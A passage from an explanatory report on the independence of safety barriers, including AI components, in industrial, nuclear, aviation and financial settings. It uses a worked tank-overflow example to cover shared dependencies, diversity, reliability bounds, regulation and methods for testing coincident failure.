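- a battery, and a valve with a spring that closes it if the power fails
- permission to close the valve without signing in to an outside service
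- its own cable to the valve, with no other equipment on it

An outage of the identity service or a frozen reading on the shared feed could no longer stop the controller. But the remote operator will still want to see the controller's readings, and an engineer may want to adjust its limit from the office. Allowing either adds a connection, and enough connections can undo the separation.

### Connections that weaken a separate safety system

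Norway's oil and gas companies face the same pressure because they want fewer people offshore and more data on land. In *Security and Independence of Process Safety and Control Systems in the Petroleum Industry*, Onshus and colleagues examined how this affects the independence of safety systems. They reviewed standards and new technology, then interviewed seven industry representatives, including suppliers of control systems and software. Their study can show where dependencies arise, but not how often they disable a barrier.

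A typical Norwegian production platform has a process control system and three safety systems, which handle process shutdown, fire and gas, and emergency shutdown. Some owners put the safety systems on a separate network. Onshus and colleagues found that this often protects less than it appears to, because many messages still have to pass between the networks. For example, the control system has to respond when a safety system shuts something down, and operators usually use the same screens for both. In the worst case, the separate network only reduces the traffic the safety systems have to handle.

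A message can also carry a wrong value that passes a range check. Many industrial instruments report a measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a safety system that should act at 8 milliamps could receive 16 and do nothing.

The next table gives some of the connections that concerned Onshus and colleagues and the remedies they propose.

| Connection | Threat to independence | Proposed remedy |
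|---|---|---|
| Shared login, directory and backup servers | One fault or intrusion can reach both control and safety systems | Avoid sharing them; otherwise put several barriers in front of them |
| Messages between the control and safety networks | A failure on one side can affect the other | Keep other protective measures and don't rely on the separate networks alone |
| Devices that collect data for analysis | They send requests or receipts into the safety system | Use one-way hardware, or a protocol in which the safety system only publishes |
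| A local 5G network | The same equipment serves every system, and a telecoms company can reconfigure it | Make sure nobody can use it as a stepping stone between control and safety |
| Handheld devices | Staff may trust wrong information, and the devices may later gain the power to send commands | Keep them out of safety-critical operations |

Strong protection at the edge of the site doesn't solve this problem. NORSOK I-002, a 2021 Norwegian standard for control systems, sets its strictest security requirements for access to the installation and much lower ones for the zone containing the safety systems. Onshus and colleagues doubt that this is the best protection against major accidents, because more people and organisations now have legitimate access to the inside.

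An alternative called zero trust requires every device to prove its identity to every other device. But the devices then need cryptographic keys, and the system that issues the keys becomes another thing they share. If the tank's controller had to get a new key from the cloud every month, it would depend on the cloud again.

### Sending data out without letting commands in

The owner can send the controller's readings to the cloud through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, a light-emitting diode sends the signal and a light-sensitive transistor receives it, and no fibre carries signals back. If this is the only link, nothing that happens in the cloud can reach the controller. The warning model still gets its data, but an intruder who takes over the cloud account can't raise the alarm limit.

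When the controller needs a new setting, someone has to travel to the site. This takes time and money, so many companies that use data diodes also build another inbound connection. Onshus and colleagues point out that this removes the guarantee of independence. They also see a need for practical guidance on updating equipment behind a diode.

Site visits are probably acceptable for the tank because its limit rarely changes. Engineers who had to adjust a limit every day would be much more likely to open a permanent connection. The owner also needs software that can send readings without waiting for a receipt, because a receipt can't travel back through the diode.

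### Updating barriers at different times

Two barriers on separate equipment can still fail on the same day if both receive the same faulty update. A staged release updates one barrier first and keeps the other on the old version until the new one has proved reliable.

The delay helps only if someone finds the fault before the delay ends. If the second barrier installs each update 14 days late and the owner or the vendor finds a fault after 10 days, the second barrier never receives it. If finding the fault takes 60 days, both barriers contain it for the last 46 days. A one-day delay would have been enough for CrowdStrike's bad file, but even three months would have been too short for Microsoft's email defect.

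The owner also has to roll out data and settings in stages, which Google did not do in the Service Control failure. A controller that runs older software than its partner but loads the same new configuration file is only partly separated from it, because an error in that file can affect both.

Pinning the version of a hosted AI model is the equivalent of keeping the old software. The owner names a particular release in each request instead of asking for the latest one, which gives them time to test a new release before adopting it. But the vendor can still retire the pinned version or change the filters around it, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable 5. If the vendor permits it, the owner can pin the model more firmly by running a copy on their own computers.

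Delaying updates to the second barrier also delays security fixes. A published fix can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. If they start using the flaw 5 days after the fix is published and the second barrier gets it after 30 days, that barrier is exposed for 25 days. The first barrier already has the fix by then, so attackers can't use the flaw against both, but they could disable the second one without anyone noticing until the next demand.

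The right delay for a security fix therefore depends on how easily an attacker can reach the barrier. Fixes for a controller behind a data diode can wait for months. A public cloud service may need them within days, so its owner would do better to test them quickly on a spare copy than to hold them for the usual period.

Ashmore and colleagues suggest that running an older version of a program alongside the newest one can be a cheap form of diversity. This may work if the update only improved performance, but they rule it out if the update corrected a safety fault. The two versions will also share most of their code, and therefore probably most of their undiscovered faults.

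### How much to change

Separate equipment and staggered updates do little to protect against mistakes that both barriers contain from the start. To protect against those, the owner has to build the barriers differently from each other. The options below start with the smallest change.

| What changes | Example for the tank | What the barriers may still share |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The alarm assistant uses another model from the same vendor | Training data, testing methods and the vendor itself |
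| The vendor | The assistant uses a rival's model | Much of the public training text, and perhaps the same cloud |
| The kind of input | A program compares the delivered volume with the free space in the tank | A wrong figure for the tank's size |
| The physical principle | A pressure gauge at the bottom supplements a radar gauge at the top | A wrong alarm limit, or the same technician |
| The method | A float closes the valve mechanically | A wrong drawing of the tank, or the same maintenance crew |

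Giving a second barrier a different kind of input changes which cases are difficult for it. Foam can disrupt a radar gauge mounted above the surface, but it does not affect a flow meter in the pipeline. A second radar gauge would have much the same problem as the first. It would help mainly if one gauge broke, or if a program failed only on a very specific reading that the other gauge happened not to give. Ashmore and colleagues make the same point about aircraft, where two working sensors that measure the same air are unlikely to give very different data.

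A different physical principle also brings its own weaknesses. A pressure gauge measures the level by the weight of the liquid above it, so it will read too low if the site starts to store a lighter liquid. That is acceptable if the radar gauge still works with the lighter liquid. Both methods may have difficult cases, but the owner wants them to have few in common.

The table is ordered by how much changes, and a larger change does not always add more safety. The tank's original shutdown controller already used a fixed rule instead of a learned model, but a frozen level feed defeated it along with the two AI products. A rival vendor's model with its own sensor might have backed up the warning model better than a fixed rule that read the same feed.

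### Different functions in a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators are wary of relying on several versions of one program. Ashmore and colleagues quote guidance in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that versions written from the same requirements may not fail independently. They also quote a common position, revised in 2022, in which nuclear regulators from several countries ask for an analysis of software failures that could cross every computer-based barrier. These regulators acknowledge that the choice of methods for achieving diversity rests on engineering judgement, with limited support from research.

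Nuclear plants can instead give each barrier a different function. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a usual arrangement of three systems in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant moves towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system acts to keep it running within that range. If it crosses certain limits anyway, a shutdown system stops the plant.

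These systems have different jobs, so they don't need the same specification. The shutdown system can work from a much simpler description of the plant. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of using limits on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow instead of detailed measurements of the reactor core. The simpler system may stop the plant when a fuller calculation would have shown that it was safe, but it is easier to check.

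The limitation system's main benefit is that it prevents some shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. Suppose the control system lets the plant drift towards its limits ten times a year, and the limitation system corrects nine of those cases. The shutdown system then has to act once a year instead of ten times. That doesn't necessarily make the plant ten times safer, because the remaining case may be the hardest of the ten. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore base their safety claim on the shutdown system alone.

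### Dissimilar flight computers on the Airbus A320

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with digital electrical flight controls. Airbus gave it two types of flight-control computer, as Ashmore and colleagues describe:

| | ELAC | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Elevators and ailerons | Spoilers and elevators |
| Manufacturer | Thomson-CSF | SFENA and Aérospatiale |
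| Processor | Motorola 68010 | Intel 80186 |
| Software | One program for control, another for monitoring | One program for control, another for monitoring |

The aircraft therefore has four different programs. Within each computer, the monitoring program checks the control program's output. If the two differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. One computer is enough to control the aircraft. If every computer fails, the pilots still have a mechanical link to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, so they can steer and raise or lower the nose.

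By December 1992 the A320 fleet had flown 1.5 million hours, and the second type of computer, the SEC, had been needed at least once. The air conditioning failed on an aircraft whose two ELACs came from a batch with a component that couldn't tolerate the required range of temperatures. Both ELACs stopped, and the SECs took over. A third ELAC from the same batch would probably have stopped too.

Heat and a bad component caused that failure, so it is weak evidence of how well the four programs protect against one another's errors. Airbus didn't claim a figure for that protection. It developed all the software to the strictest civil standard of the time and treated the differences between the programs as an extra precaution. It also met its safety targets for the electrical system without counting the mechanical backup.

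It can be hard to keep development teams independent. When Boeing was working on the 7J7, a project that led to the 777's flight controls, its separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. On the 777, each of three identical flight computers contains three different processors. Separate teams wrote the software, but all in the same language, and Ashmore and colleagues conclude that most of the diversity comes from the processors and the compilers that translate the code for them.

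### A small backup that can override a complex system

A complex barrier can work very well but be impossible to check fully. One response is to let it operate normally but give a much simpler system the power to override it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this for AI because nobody yet understands a learned model well enough to show that it will work in every situation. Engineers can then concentrate their checking on the simpler system.

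Their example is an uncrewed aircraft that an AI system flies inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and conventional guidance takes over if the aircraft reaches the boundary. Neither backup system needs to interpret the AI system's behavior. For the tank, the equivalent is a program of a few lines that closes the valve when a pressure reading reaches a fixed limit.

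A landing at Taipei on 14 June 2020 shows the value of a backup that works without the complex system. According to Ashmore and colleagues, all three primary flight-control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time at touchdown. The pilots lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes because all three depended on those computers. They braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without another known failure of this kind.

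The backup loses much of its value if it relies on the complex system's picture of the world. For example, a safety program in a self-driving car may check every planned movement against the positions of nearby people and vehicles. If the AI system that supplies those positions has missed a pedestrian, the check will approve a path that hits her. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements, and every one they consider strongly assured has a conventional backup that doesn't rely on the AI's picture of the world.

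However, simple backups can be crude. Emergency braking helps when there is an obstacle ahead, but it does not prevent many other kinds of road accident, and a car that brakes hard for every cardboard box is also dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a middle layer, like the nuclear limitation system, in which a second AI system avoids trouble early so that the crude backup seldom has to act. They also suggest changing the task to suit the backup. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track does not need sophisticated perception.

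### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Littlewood and Rushby published a rule in 2012 for calculating the benefit of this design. Suppose a complex channel and a simple one can each bring the plant to its safe state. Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and let q be the probability that the simple channel contains any fault that could ever make it fail. Then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p × q

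If the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one has a fault, both fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

This resembles the multiplication for independent barriers, but q is the chance that the simple channel has any fault at all, not the rate at which it fails. If the simple channel has no fault, it works on every demand and the complex channel's failures do no harm. If it has a fault, the worst-case assumption behind the rule is that it fails every time the complex channel does. The pair then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but the chance of being in this situation is only 1 in 100.

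The argument's main advantage over multiplying two failure rates is that it holds even if the same demands are difficult for both channels. If one ordinary barrier fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and another on 1 in 100, both could fail on as many as 1 in 1,000, because every failure of the first might coincide with a failure of the second.

If 100 plants have simple channels that were checked equally carefully, on average 99 of those channels have no fault, and those plants never lose both channels. The remaining plant may lose both on 1 demand in 1,000. Since nobody knows which plant that is, 1 in 100,000 is an average over the owners' uncertainty and need not be the actual failure rate of any plant.

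The two numbers need different kinds of evidence. An owner can estimate p by testing, and about 3,000 random tests without a failure would support a p of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even this modest level is demanding, because the tests have to match the demands that occur in use. The value of q expresses how confident engineers are that the program has no faults, after reviewing, testing and perhaps mathematically proving it, so nobody can measure it by counting failures. A q of 1 in 100 is plausible for a program that compares two numbers, but hardly for a large language model.

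### What the bound leaves out

The rule assumes a correct specification. If an engineer gives both channels the limit for a taller tank, the simple program may follow its specification and still let the tank overflow. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such a mistake could increase the probability of failure on demand by as much as 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the bound.

This may well be the weakest assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the earlier work of setting those requirements, and give the 737 MAX crashes as an example.

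Sound inputs are just as important, because the pair can't fail less often than a sensor or valve they share, as happened with the tank's identity service. The bound also covers only faults in the simple channel's design, so the analyst has to account separately for equipment failures. If the simple channel's separate sensor and valve fail on 1 demand in 100, independently of the complex channel, they add another 1 in 100,000 to the pair's chance of failure on demand.

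The estimates of p and q can also be linked. Suppose one company built both channels, and the owner can't tell whether it was careful or careless. If it was careful, p is 0.0002 and q is 0.002. If it was careless, both are nine times as high. With an even chance of each, the averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of p × q is 1.64 in 100,000, about two-thirds more than the product of the averages. Littlewood and Rushby's paper also covers this linked uncertainty, which requires an additional estimate of the doubt that the channels share.

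The numbers apply only to the versions that engineers checked. A new release of the AI model changes p, and an edit to the simple program changes q. The basic bound also does not cover needless stops, which could tempt staff to switch the backup off.

### Trade-offs of several clouds and several models

A second cloud provider protects against an outage at the first, but it may run the same model. Access to Fable 5 through two cloud companies would not have helped when Anthropic withdrew it. The owner needs to ask separately who made each model, who runs it and which other services it depends on.

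A much weaker second model can also make the system worse, depending on how the owner uses it. Suppose the first model misses 1% of dangerous levels, the second misses 5%, and an outage stops the first for 5% of the year. Both models' misses are independent of the cause of the outage.

| Arrangement | Dangerous levels missed over the year |
|---|---|
| Better model only, with no replacement during the outage | 5.95% |
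| Weaker model used only during the outage | 1.2% |
| Requests split evenly between the models, with the weaker one taking all of them during the outage | 3.1% |

The weaker model is clearly worth having, but splitting the readings evenly between the two models more than doubles the number of misses compared with keeping the weaker one in reserve. If both models examined every reading and either could raise the alarm, the pair would miss no more than the better model alone. They would also raise more false alarms, and an operator who receives too many may start to ignore alarms.

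A plant that can change between two models or clouds also needs a switch to trigger the change, and that switch can become a new shared dependency. Suppose two clouds are each unavailable 0.1% of the time, independently of each other. Both are down only 0.0001% of the time. But if all requests pass through a switch that is unavailable 0.05% of the time, the plant still has about half the downtime it had with one cloud and no switch.

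Switching to a backup can also fail. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which a naval command program could return to an earlier state and try different code whenever a result failed a test. The mechanism dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or about 74%. The experimenters thought the prototype code for saving and restoring the program's state had limited the result.

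Combining several inputs is also risky, because a poor method of combining them can waste the benefit of having different kinds of sensor. The Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the software then kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object as it gave priority to different sensors, so it never determined where she was heading.

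If each barrier can close a valve by itself, the tank needs no switch, and no program has to determine which barrier is right.

### Processes that cannot simply stop

That arrangement works only because a closed valve is safe for the tank. But closing it too quickly could send a pressure wave back through the pipeline, so the valve has to close gradually or the pump has to stop first. Onshus and colleagues note that shutdowns and restarts on oil and gas installations carry their own risks.

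Shutting down an aircraft's flight controls in the air does not make it safe in the way that closing a valve can make an industrial process safe, so the A320's designers had to provide other computers that could keep flying it. Such a backup has to do much more than one that stops a process, which makes it larger, harder to check and more likely to contain a fault. That higher chance of a fault weakens the result that Littlewood and Rushby's bound gives.

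A process that can coast may tolerate a short interruption in control. Ashmore and colleagues mention a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The pilot didn't notice because the aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to keep flying. The same failure during a landing might have been fatal, so an owner who relies on a restart has to know how long the process can safely run without control.

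Where a system has no safe state, it may be better to create one. A hospital can keep a hand-operated pump beside a ventilator, and a chemical plant can provide an empty vessel to receive a reacting mixture. Neither measure requires more reliable computers.

### The tank redesigned

The tank's owner can now combine these methods. The warning model stays in the cloud because it may detect trouble early, but nothing else depends on it. The two barriers at the site are the shutdown controller and a new mechanical float.

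| Change | Shared causes it removes |
|---|---|
| The controller moves to the site and gets its own pressure gauge | False readings from the old level sensor, and faults in the program that distributes them |
| It needs no outside sign-in, and its valve closes if power fails | Outages of the cloud, the identity service and the power supply |
| A data diode carries its readings to the cloud | Intrusions and faulty commands that arrive through the cloud |
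| A mechanical float closes a second valve | Software faults, and a fault in the first valve |
| The alarm assistant uses a pinned model from a second vendor | Withdrawal or a bad update of the first vendor's model, and some shared mistakes |
| A send-only transmitter at the site phones the operator when the level is high | Failure of the assistant to put the urgent alarm first |
| Engineers set one barrier at a time, after measuring the tank | Most mistakes that would otherwise spread through a shared configuration file |

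Several shared causes remain. The two AI products still read the old level sensor and may still make some of the same mistakes, so it is safer to count them and the operator as one barrier. A sticky liquid could block the pressure gauge's connection and jam the float. The engineer who sets the controller's limit and the fitter who mounts the float may both use the same wrong drawing. One maintenance crew could leave both devices out of action, as the contractor did with the switch at Buncefield, and a fire or flood could destroy both.

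In a rough calculation, these remaining causes account for most overflows. Suppose that in the original design the level feed and the identity service each defeated all three barriers on 1 demand in 1,000. Together they would have caused about 2,000 overflows per million demands. Adding the 45 from the vendor's model and the controller failing together gives about 2,045 per million, or one overflow in about 49 years at ten demands a year.

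Suppose that in the new design the cloud products and the operator together fail on 1 demand in 50, and the controller and the float each fail on 1 in 100. Separate faults would defeat all three on 2 demands per million. A beta factor accounts for the remaining shared causes. Onshus and colleagues note that, under IEC 61508, a factor below 0.5% is considered hard to justify for logic. Applied to a barrier that fails on 1 demand in 100, a factor of 0.5% adds 50 failures per million demands, and a factor of 5% adds 500.

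The redesigned tank would therefore overflow on 52 to 502 demands per million, or once in about 200 to 1,900 years. That is 4 to 39 times less often than before, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes at the site. Adding a model from a third vendor could reduce only the other 2 failures per million. The owner would gain more by having different crews service the float and the controller in different months, and having someone check the drawing against the tank.

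## How independence is required, checked and measured

The estimate for the redesigned tank runs from 52 to 502 overflows per million demands because nobody has measured how often the controller and the float would fail together. An inspector or an insurer could reasonably ask the owner for better evidence. Current rules specify which systems the owner has to keep apart but give much less guidance on showing that the barriers are independent.

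### Rules on control, safety and review

Norway's petroleum rules require each main safety system on an installation to be able to work independently of other systems. The next table compares this requirement with two international standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, as Onshus and colleagues quote them, and with IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software and other systems.

| Rule | What has to be independent | What it still permits |
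|---|---|---|
| Norwegian petroleum rules | Each safety system from other systems, and two levels of process safety from each other | Connections through which a failure elsewhere can't harm the safety system |
| IEC 61508 | The control system from the safety systems and other protective measures | A chance of joint failure that is "sufficiently low" |
| IEC 61511 | The safety system from any control system that doesn't meet the standard | Shared equipment, if a fault in it doesn't compromise the safety functions |
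| IEEE 1012 | Reviewers from developers, in technical, managerial and financial terms | The same AI model on both sides |

Under the Norwegian test, one isolated fault must not defeat both levels of process safety. The original tank would have failed because a frozen level feed defeated all the tank's protection. The redesigned tank is harder to judge. Its controller and float share no equipment, but one wrong drawing could defeat both, and it isn't clear whether "isolated fault" covers a mistake in a document.

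The standards leave a lot to judgement. IEC 61508 advises against shared components, auxiliary systems, and operating and testing procedures, but Onshus and colleagues point out that it neither defines independence nor explains how to document it. They read IEC 61511 as requiring separate control and safety systems in practice, because ordinary control systems don't normally meet that standard. Meeting it would probably be even harder for a control system built on an AI model.

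Even together, the usual safety analyses can leave an owner without a list of what the barriers share. A full risk analysis of an offshore installation normally starts from a leak, so it hardly covers the control and shutdown systems that should have prevented the leak. A reliability analysis goes into more detail, but usually for one system at a time.

### Separate reviewers with the same model

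IEEE 1012 applies to the people who check a system. As Ghanem describes it, a review is fully independent if the reviewing organisation has technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Broadly, the reviewers form their own view of the problem, answer to different managers and don't rely on the developer for their budget.

Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model, or models with a common base. For example, the software company and the outside security firm described earlier had separate managers and owners but used the same model.

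A strict reader might say that technical independence should cover the reviewers' tools, including their models. That would rule out two firms that license the same model, but it would be much harder to apply to two products that have different names and don't disclose that they derive from the same model. Ghanem still finds the three conditions useful for human reviewers, but for models he also wants a measurement.

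### What regulators have found about AI in barriers

In May 2025 Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, sent the industry a memorandum confirming that its requirements for risk and barrier management also apply to AI. *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, an interview in Havtil's journal, reports that companies often manage the risks of each AI system separately, without considering how the systems will work together. For the original tank, that would mean separate assessments of the warning model and the alarm assistant. Even if both were accurate, neither would cover the fact that the two products use the same vendor's model.

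Havtil also found that many companies rely on a person to watch the AI and step in when it fails, although people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods. The industry had no criteria for reporting incidents that involve AI, and the regulator had received no such reports. The lack of reports therefore shows very little about how often AI barriers fail, alone or together. *Risk Management and Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence in a High Hazard Industry* (Lootz, Bergh and Heide, 2025), the conference paper behind the interview, argues that uncertainty should carry more weight in risk management when a company introduces AI.

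The oil company Equinor expects technical barriers to be independent of one another as far as practicable. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), a paper by three Equinor staff, distinguishes three roles for AI. It can act as a barrier (for example, by shutting down equipment), monitor the condition of other barriers, or help operators with safety-critical tasks. A count of shared dependencies could easily miss a monitoring system, because the system isn't itself a barrier. If one AI system wrongly reports that both the controller and the float are in good order, nobody repairs either.

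The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a broader study from the safety consultancy Adelard. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) offers non-binding advice. It concludes that nobody can currently show AI components to be as reliable as conventional technology, so the safety argument has to depend mainly on the rest of the system.

Adelard warns that dividing a task among many identical AI systems may bring little benefit, because one systematic fault could make them all fail. Developers could vary the systems slightly, for instance by training them on different parts of the data or presenting the data in a different order. But the effects are unpredictable, so each version would need its own tests. If the requirements are incomplete or the training data is incorrect, the systems may need to differ much more.

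Automatic monitors can have the same weakness. One type reads the AI model's internal state, such as its stated confidence, and is usually part of the model or depends on its output. Another type looks for unfamiliar inputs, but it learns what is familiar from the training data. If the tank's warning model had learned to treat a faulty sensor's readings as normal, this monitor would accept them too. A fixed limit on the model's output is easier to check, but it also restricts what the model can do.

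When a monitor detects a problem, Adelard expects the AI system will usually have to hand over to a person, because companies tend to use AI where no conventional program can do the job. Such a handover relies on the human supervision that Havtil thinks companies already trust too much.

### Supervision of shared suppliers in finance

Financial regulators now supervise some technology suppliers directly. EU authorities had designated 19 providers as critical by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. The UK's first four designations, which cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle companies, took effect on 13 July. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the UK total reached nine in November. The regulators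 are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this supervision, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

The UK's critical third parties regime covers only the services that matter to the financial system as a whole, and each bank remains responsible for its own supplier risks. Parliament's Treasury Committee has noted that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

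This supervision mainly addresses concentration, the danger that one supplier's failure disrupts many firms at once. Reducing concentration doesn't necessarily make one firm's barriers independent of each other, and a less concentrated sector can have less independent barriers. Suppose 100 banks each have two fraud checks. If every bank runs its first check on cloud A and its second on cloud B, the sector is highly concentrated, but an outage of either cloud leaves each bank with one check. If the banks are instead spread evenly over 20 clouds and each runs both checks on the same cloud, an outage of one cloud affects only five banks but disables both checks at each of them.

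### Tracing what the barriers share

The tank's owner can find many shared dependencies by reviewing documents. The owner starts by listing everything each barrier needs or came from: sensors, data, models, networks, power, settings, drawings, and the people who install, test and repair the equipment. Invoices and work orders help because a clock service or calibration firm may appear only there.

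The owner then asks each supplier what it depends on in turn. Suppose the owner of the redesigned tank has hired different maintenance firms for the controller and the float, and finds the following:

| Barrier | Direct suppliers and inputs | What those depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud products and operator | Old level sensor, two AI vendors, phone transmitter | Both vendors rent from one cloud; the sensor and the transmitter use one mobile mast |
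| Shutdown controller | Pressure gauge, alarm limit, maintenance firm A | The limit comes from the tank drawing; firm A hires its technician from an agency |
| Float | Float and second valve, mounting height, maintenance firm B | The height comes from the tank drawing; firm B uses the same agency |

The next step is to mark the items that appear twice, which here are the cloud, the mast, the drawing and the agency. The cloud and the mast are both inside one barrier, so losing either weakens that barrier but doesn't affect the other two. The drawing and the agency matter more because the controller and the float both depend on them. Checking only the maintenance contracts would have shown two separate firms and missed the shared agency.

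The tracing needs a limit, since almost every supplier eventually depends on the same electricity grid. One reasonable rule is to follow a branch only as long as the barrier needs the item in order to act. The controller's valve closes when the power fails, so the owner doesn't have to investigate the power company's suppliers.

Some suppliers will decline to answer, and others will change their own suppliers later, as Cloudflare did when it removed a storage provider. It is safer to treat an unanswered question as a possible shared dependency and to repeat the check whenever a contract or product changes.

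### Switching off and corrupting shared items

The list may be wrong, so the last step is to disable each shared item and see which barriers still work. The owner should do this when no delivery is in progress, by sending the electronic barriers simulated readings of a rising level and lifting the float by hand. Engineers write down beforehand which barriers they expect to act. If a barrier fails unexpectedly, or works when they expected it to fail, the list needs correcting.

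A short test can miss a dependency. Suppose again that each of the three barriers on the original tank renewed its sign-in every 12 hours, at unrelated times. If engineers had blocked the identity service for one hour, there would have been a (11/12)³ chance, or about 77%, that no barrier needed the service and all three passed. Blocking the service for more than 12 hours would have exposed the dependency every time.

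Engineers also need to test each shared item with false values, because a barrier that handles a missing input correctly may still accept a wrong one. The false values should be plausible, since an impossible level such as minus 40 metres tests only the range check. The owner can't alter a vendor's hosted model, but a test program between the model and the plant can replace the model's outputs.

| Shared item | How to disable it | How to corrupt it | What should still work |
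|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud behind both AI products | Block the connection for a day | Answer every request with "level normal" | Controller and float |
| Old level sensor | Disconnect it | Hold it at 5 metres, then make it read 3 metres too low | Controller and float |
| Tank drawing | Withhold it and have someone measure the tank | In an exercise, supply a copy with the wrong height | The engineer's comparison with the real tank |
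| Agency technician | Send someone else for one service | Plant a harmless fault for the technician to find | A later inspection by another person |

Testing shared items one at a time misses combinations of failures, such as the extra Teams traffic and missing servers that together brought down Microsoft's email. Twelve shared items make 66 pairs, so most owners would have to test only the pairs most likely to fail together.

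The tests can also create a common cause of failure. The people responsible for the Buncefield switch left it inoperable after testing. A crew that tests the controller and the float on the same morning could leave both inoperable, so it is better to test them on different days and have a second person confirm that each is back in service.

### The coincident-failure ratio

Disabling a shared service won't reveal that two AI models tend to overlook the same mistakes. For a model that builds software and another that checks it, Ghanem proposes the coincident-failure ratio:

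coincident-failure ratio = checker's miss rate on the builder's own faults / checker's miss rate on independently seeded faults

Seeded faults are mistakes that someone deliberately puts into the test material without using the builder. The ratio is 1 if the checker and builder are independent. A higher ratio means the checker is more likely to miss the builder's faults than other faults, and a lower ratio means it is less likely to.

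Suppose a checker misses 30 of the builder's 100 known faults and 10 of 100 seeded ones. The ratio of the two miss rates is 3. If the builder introduces a fault in 2% of program changes, about 200 of 10,000 changes will be faulty, and about 60 of those will pass the check. An analyst who relied on the seeded faults alone would have expected 20. The same ratio can be calculated for two barriers on a plant, and it was about 26 in the earlier foam example.

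Small samples make the ratio very uncertain. With 100 faults of each kind, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 5.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 of each kind and the same percentages, the interval runs from 0.7 to 13, so the checker might be independent.

Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each kind of fault. In the example, half of each set might be arithmetic mistakes and half failures to check the age of a reading. If the checker misses 5 of the 50 arithmetic mistakes in both sets, the ratio for arithmetic is 1. If it misses 25 of the builder's 50 age faults and 5 of the 50 seeded ones, the ratio for age faults is 5. The overall ratio of 3 would not show that the serious weakness is confined to age faults. He also includes matching code without faults, because a checker that rejected everything would never miss a fault.

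A low ratio doesn't make a checker good. A checker that misses 90% of both the builder's faults and seeded faults has a ratio of 1, but it is far less useful than one that misses 3% of the builder's faults and 1% of seeded faults, which has a ratio of 3.

The seeded faults should also be about as hard to find as the builder's own. If they are too obvious, the ratio will exceed 1 even for an unrelated checker. Faults that nobody has found, such as those in a blind spot all the reviewers share, make the ratio too low. Suppose the builder really made 130 faults, and the checker and everyone else missed the extra 30. The true miss rate is then 60 out of 130, or 46%, and the true ratio is 4.6.

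Ghanem has not measured the ratio for any pair of models, and he leaves each organisation to decide what value to accept. He recommends keeping the test faults confidential and changing them regularly, because an attacker who learns them can prepare for them.

### How many demands a claim needs

For two barriers such as the controller and the float, the most direct measurement is to count the demands on which both fail. Suppose there are none in n representative, independent demands. If the true chance of joint failure is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes the result only 5% likely:

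(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To support a claim of no more than 1 joint failure in 10,000 demands, the owner therefore needs about 30,000 demands without a joint failure. At ten demands a year, that would take one tank 3,000 years. One joint failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 demands.

Testing the barriers separately takes far fewer demands than testing them together, but multiplying the separate results assumes independence, which is what the owner is trying to establish. About 300 demands without a failure support a claim of 1 in 100 for each barrier, and multiplying the two gives 1 in 10,000. If both barriers faced the same 300 demands and neither failed, the result would support a joint failure rate of no more than 1 in 100.

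Detecting strong dependence takes far fewer test demands than demonstrating independence. In the foam example, two barriers failed together on about 0.25% of demands, so 1,200 random demands would have a 95% chance of including at least one joint failure. Independent barriers that each failed on 1% of demands would have only about an 11% chance of a joint failure over the same number of demands.

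### Rare conditions, updates and undisclosed training data

The 3/n bound holds for simulated demands only if they resemble real ones. Suppose the owner has records of 20 real demands and makes 1,500 versions of each by adding small random changes. A computer might run all 30,000 tests overnight, but they still include only 20 samples of the weather, the liquid and the state of the equipment. If none of the 20 involved foam, the owner can conclude only that foam probably occurs on fewer than 14% of demands.

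Developers often split a data set into training and test parts. Adelard points out that such a test can't reveal a systematic gap in the data, because both parts have it. The owner can add more tests for a known condition such as foam and weight the results by how often it occurs, but that frequency may be just as uncertain, and this method can't cover conditions that nobody has thought of.

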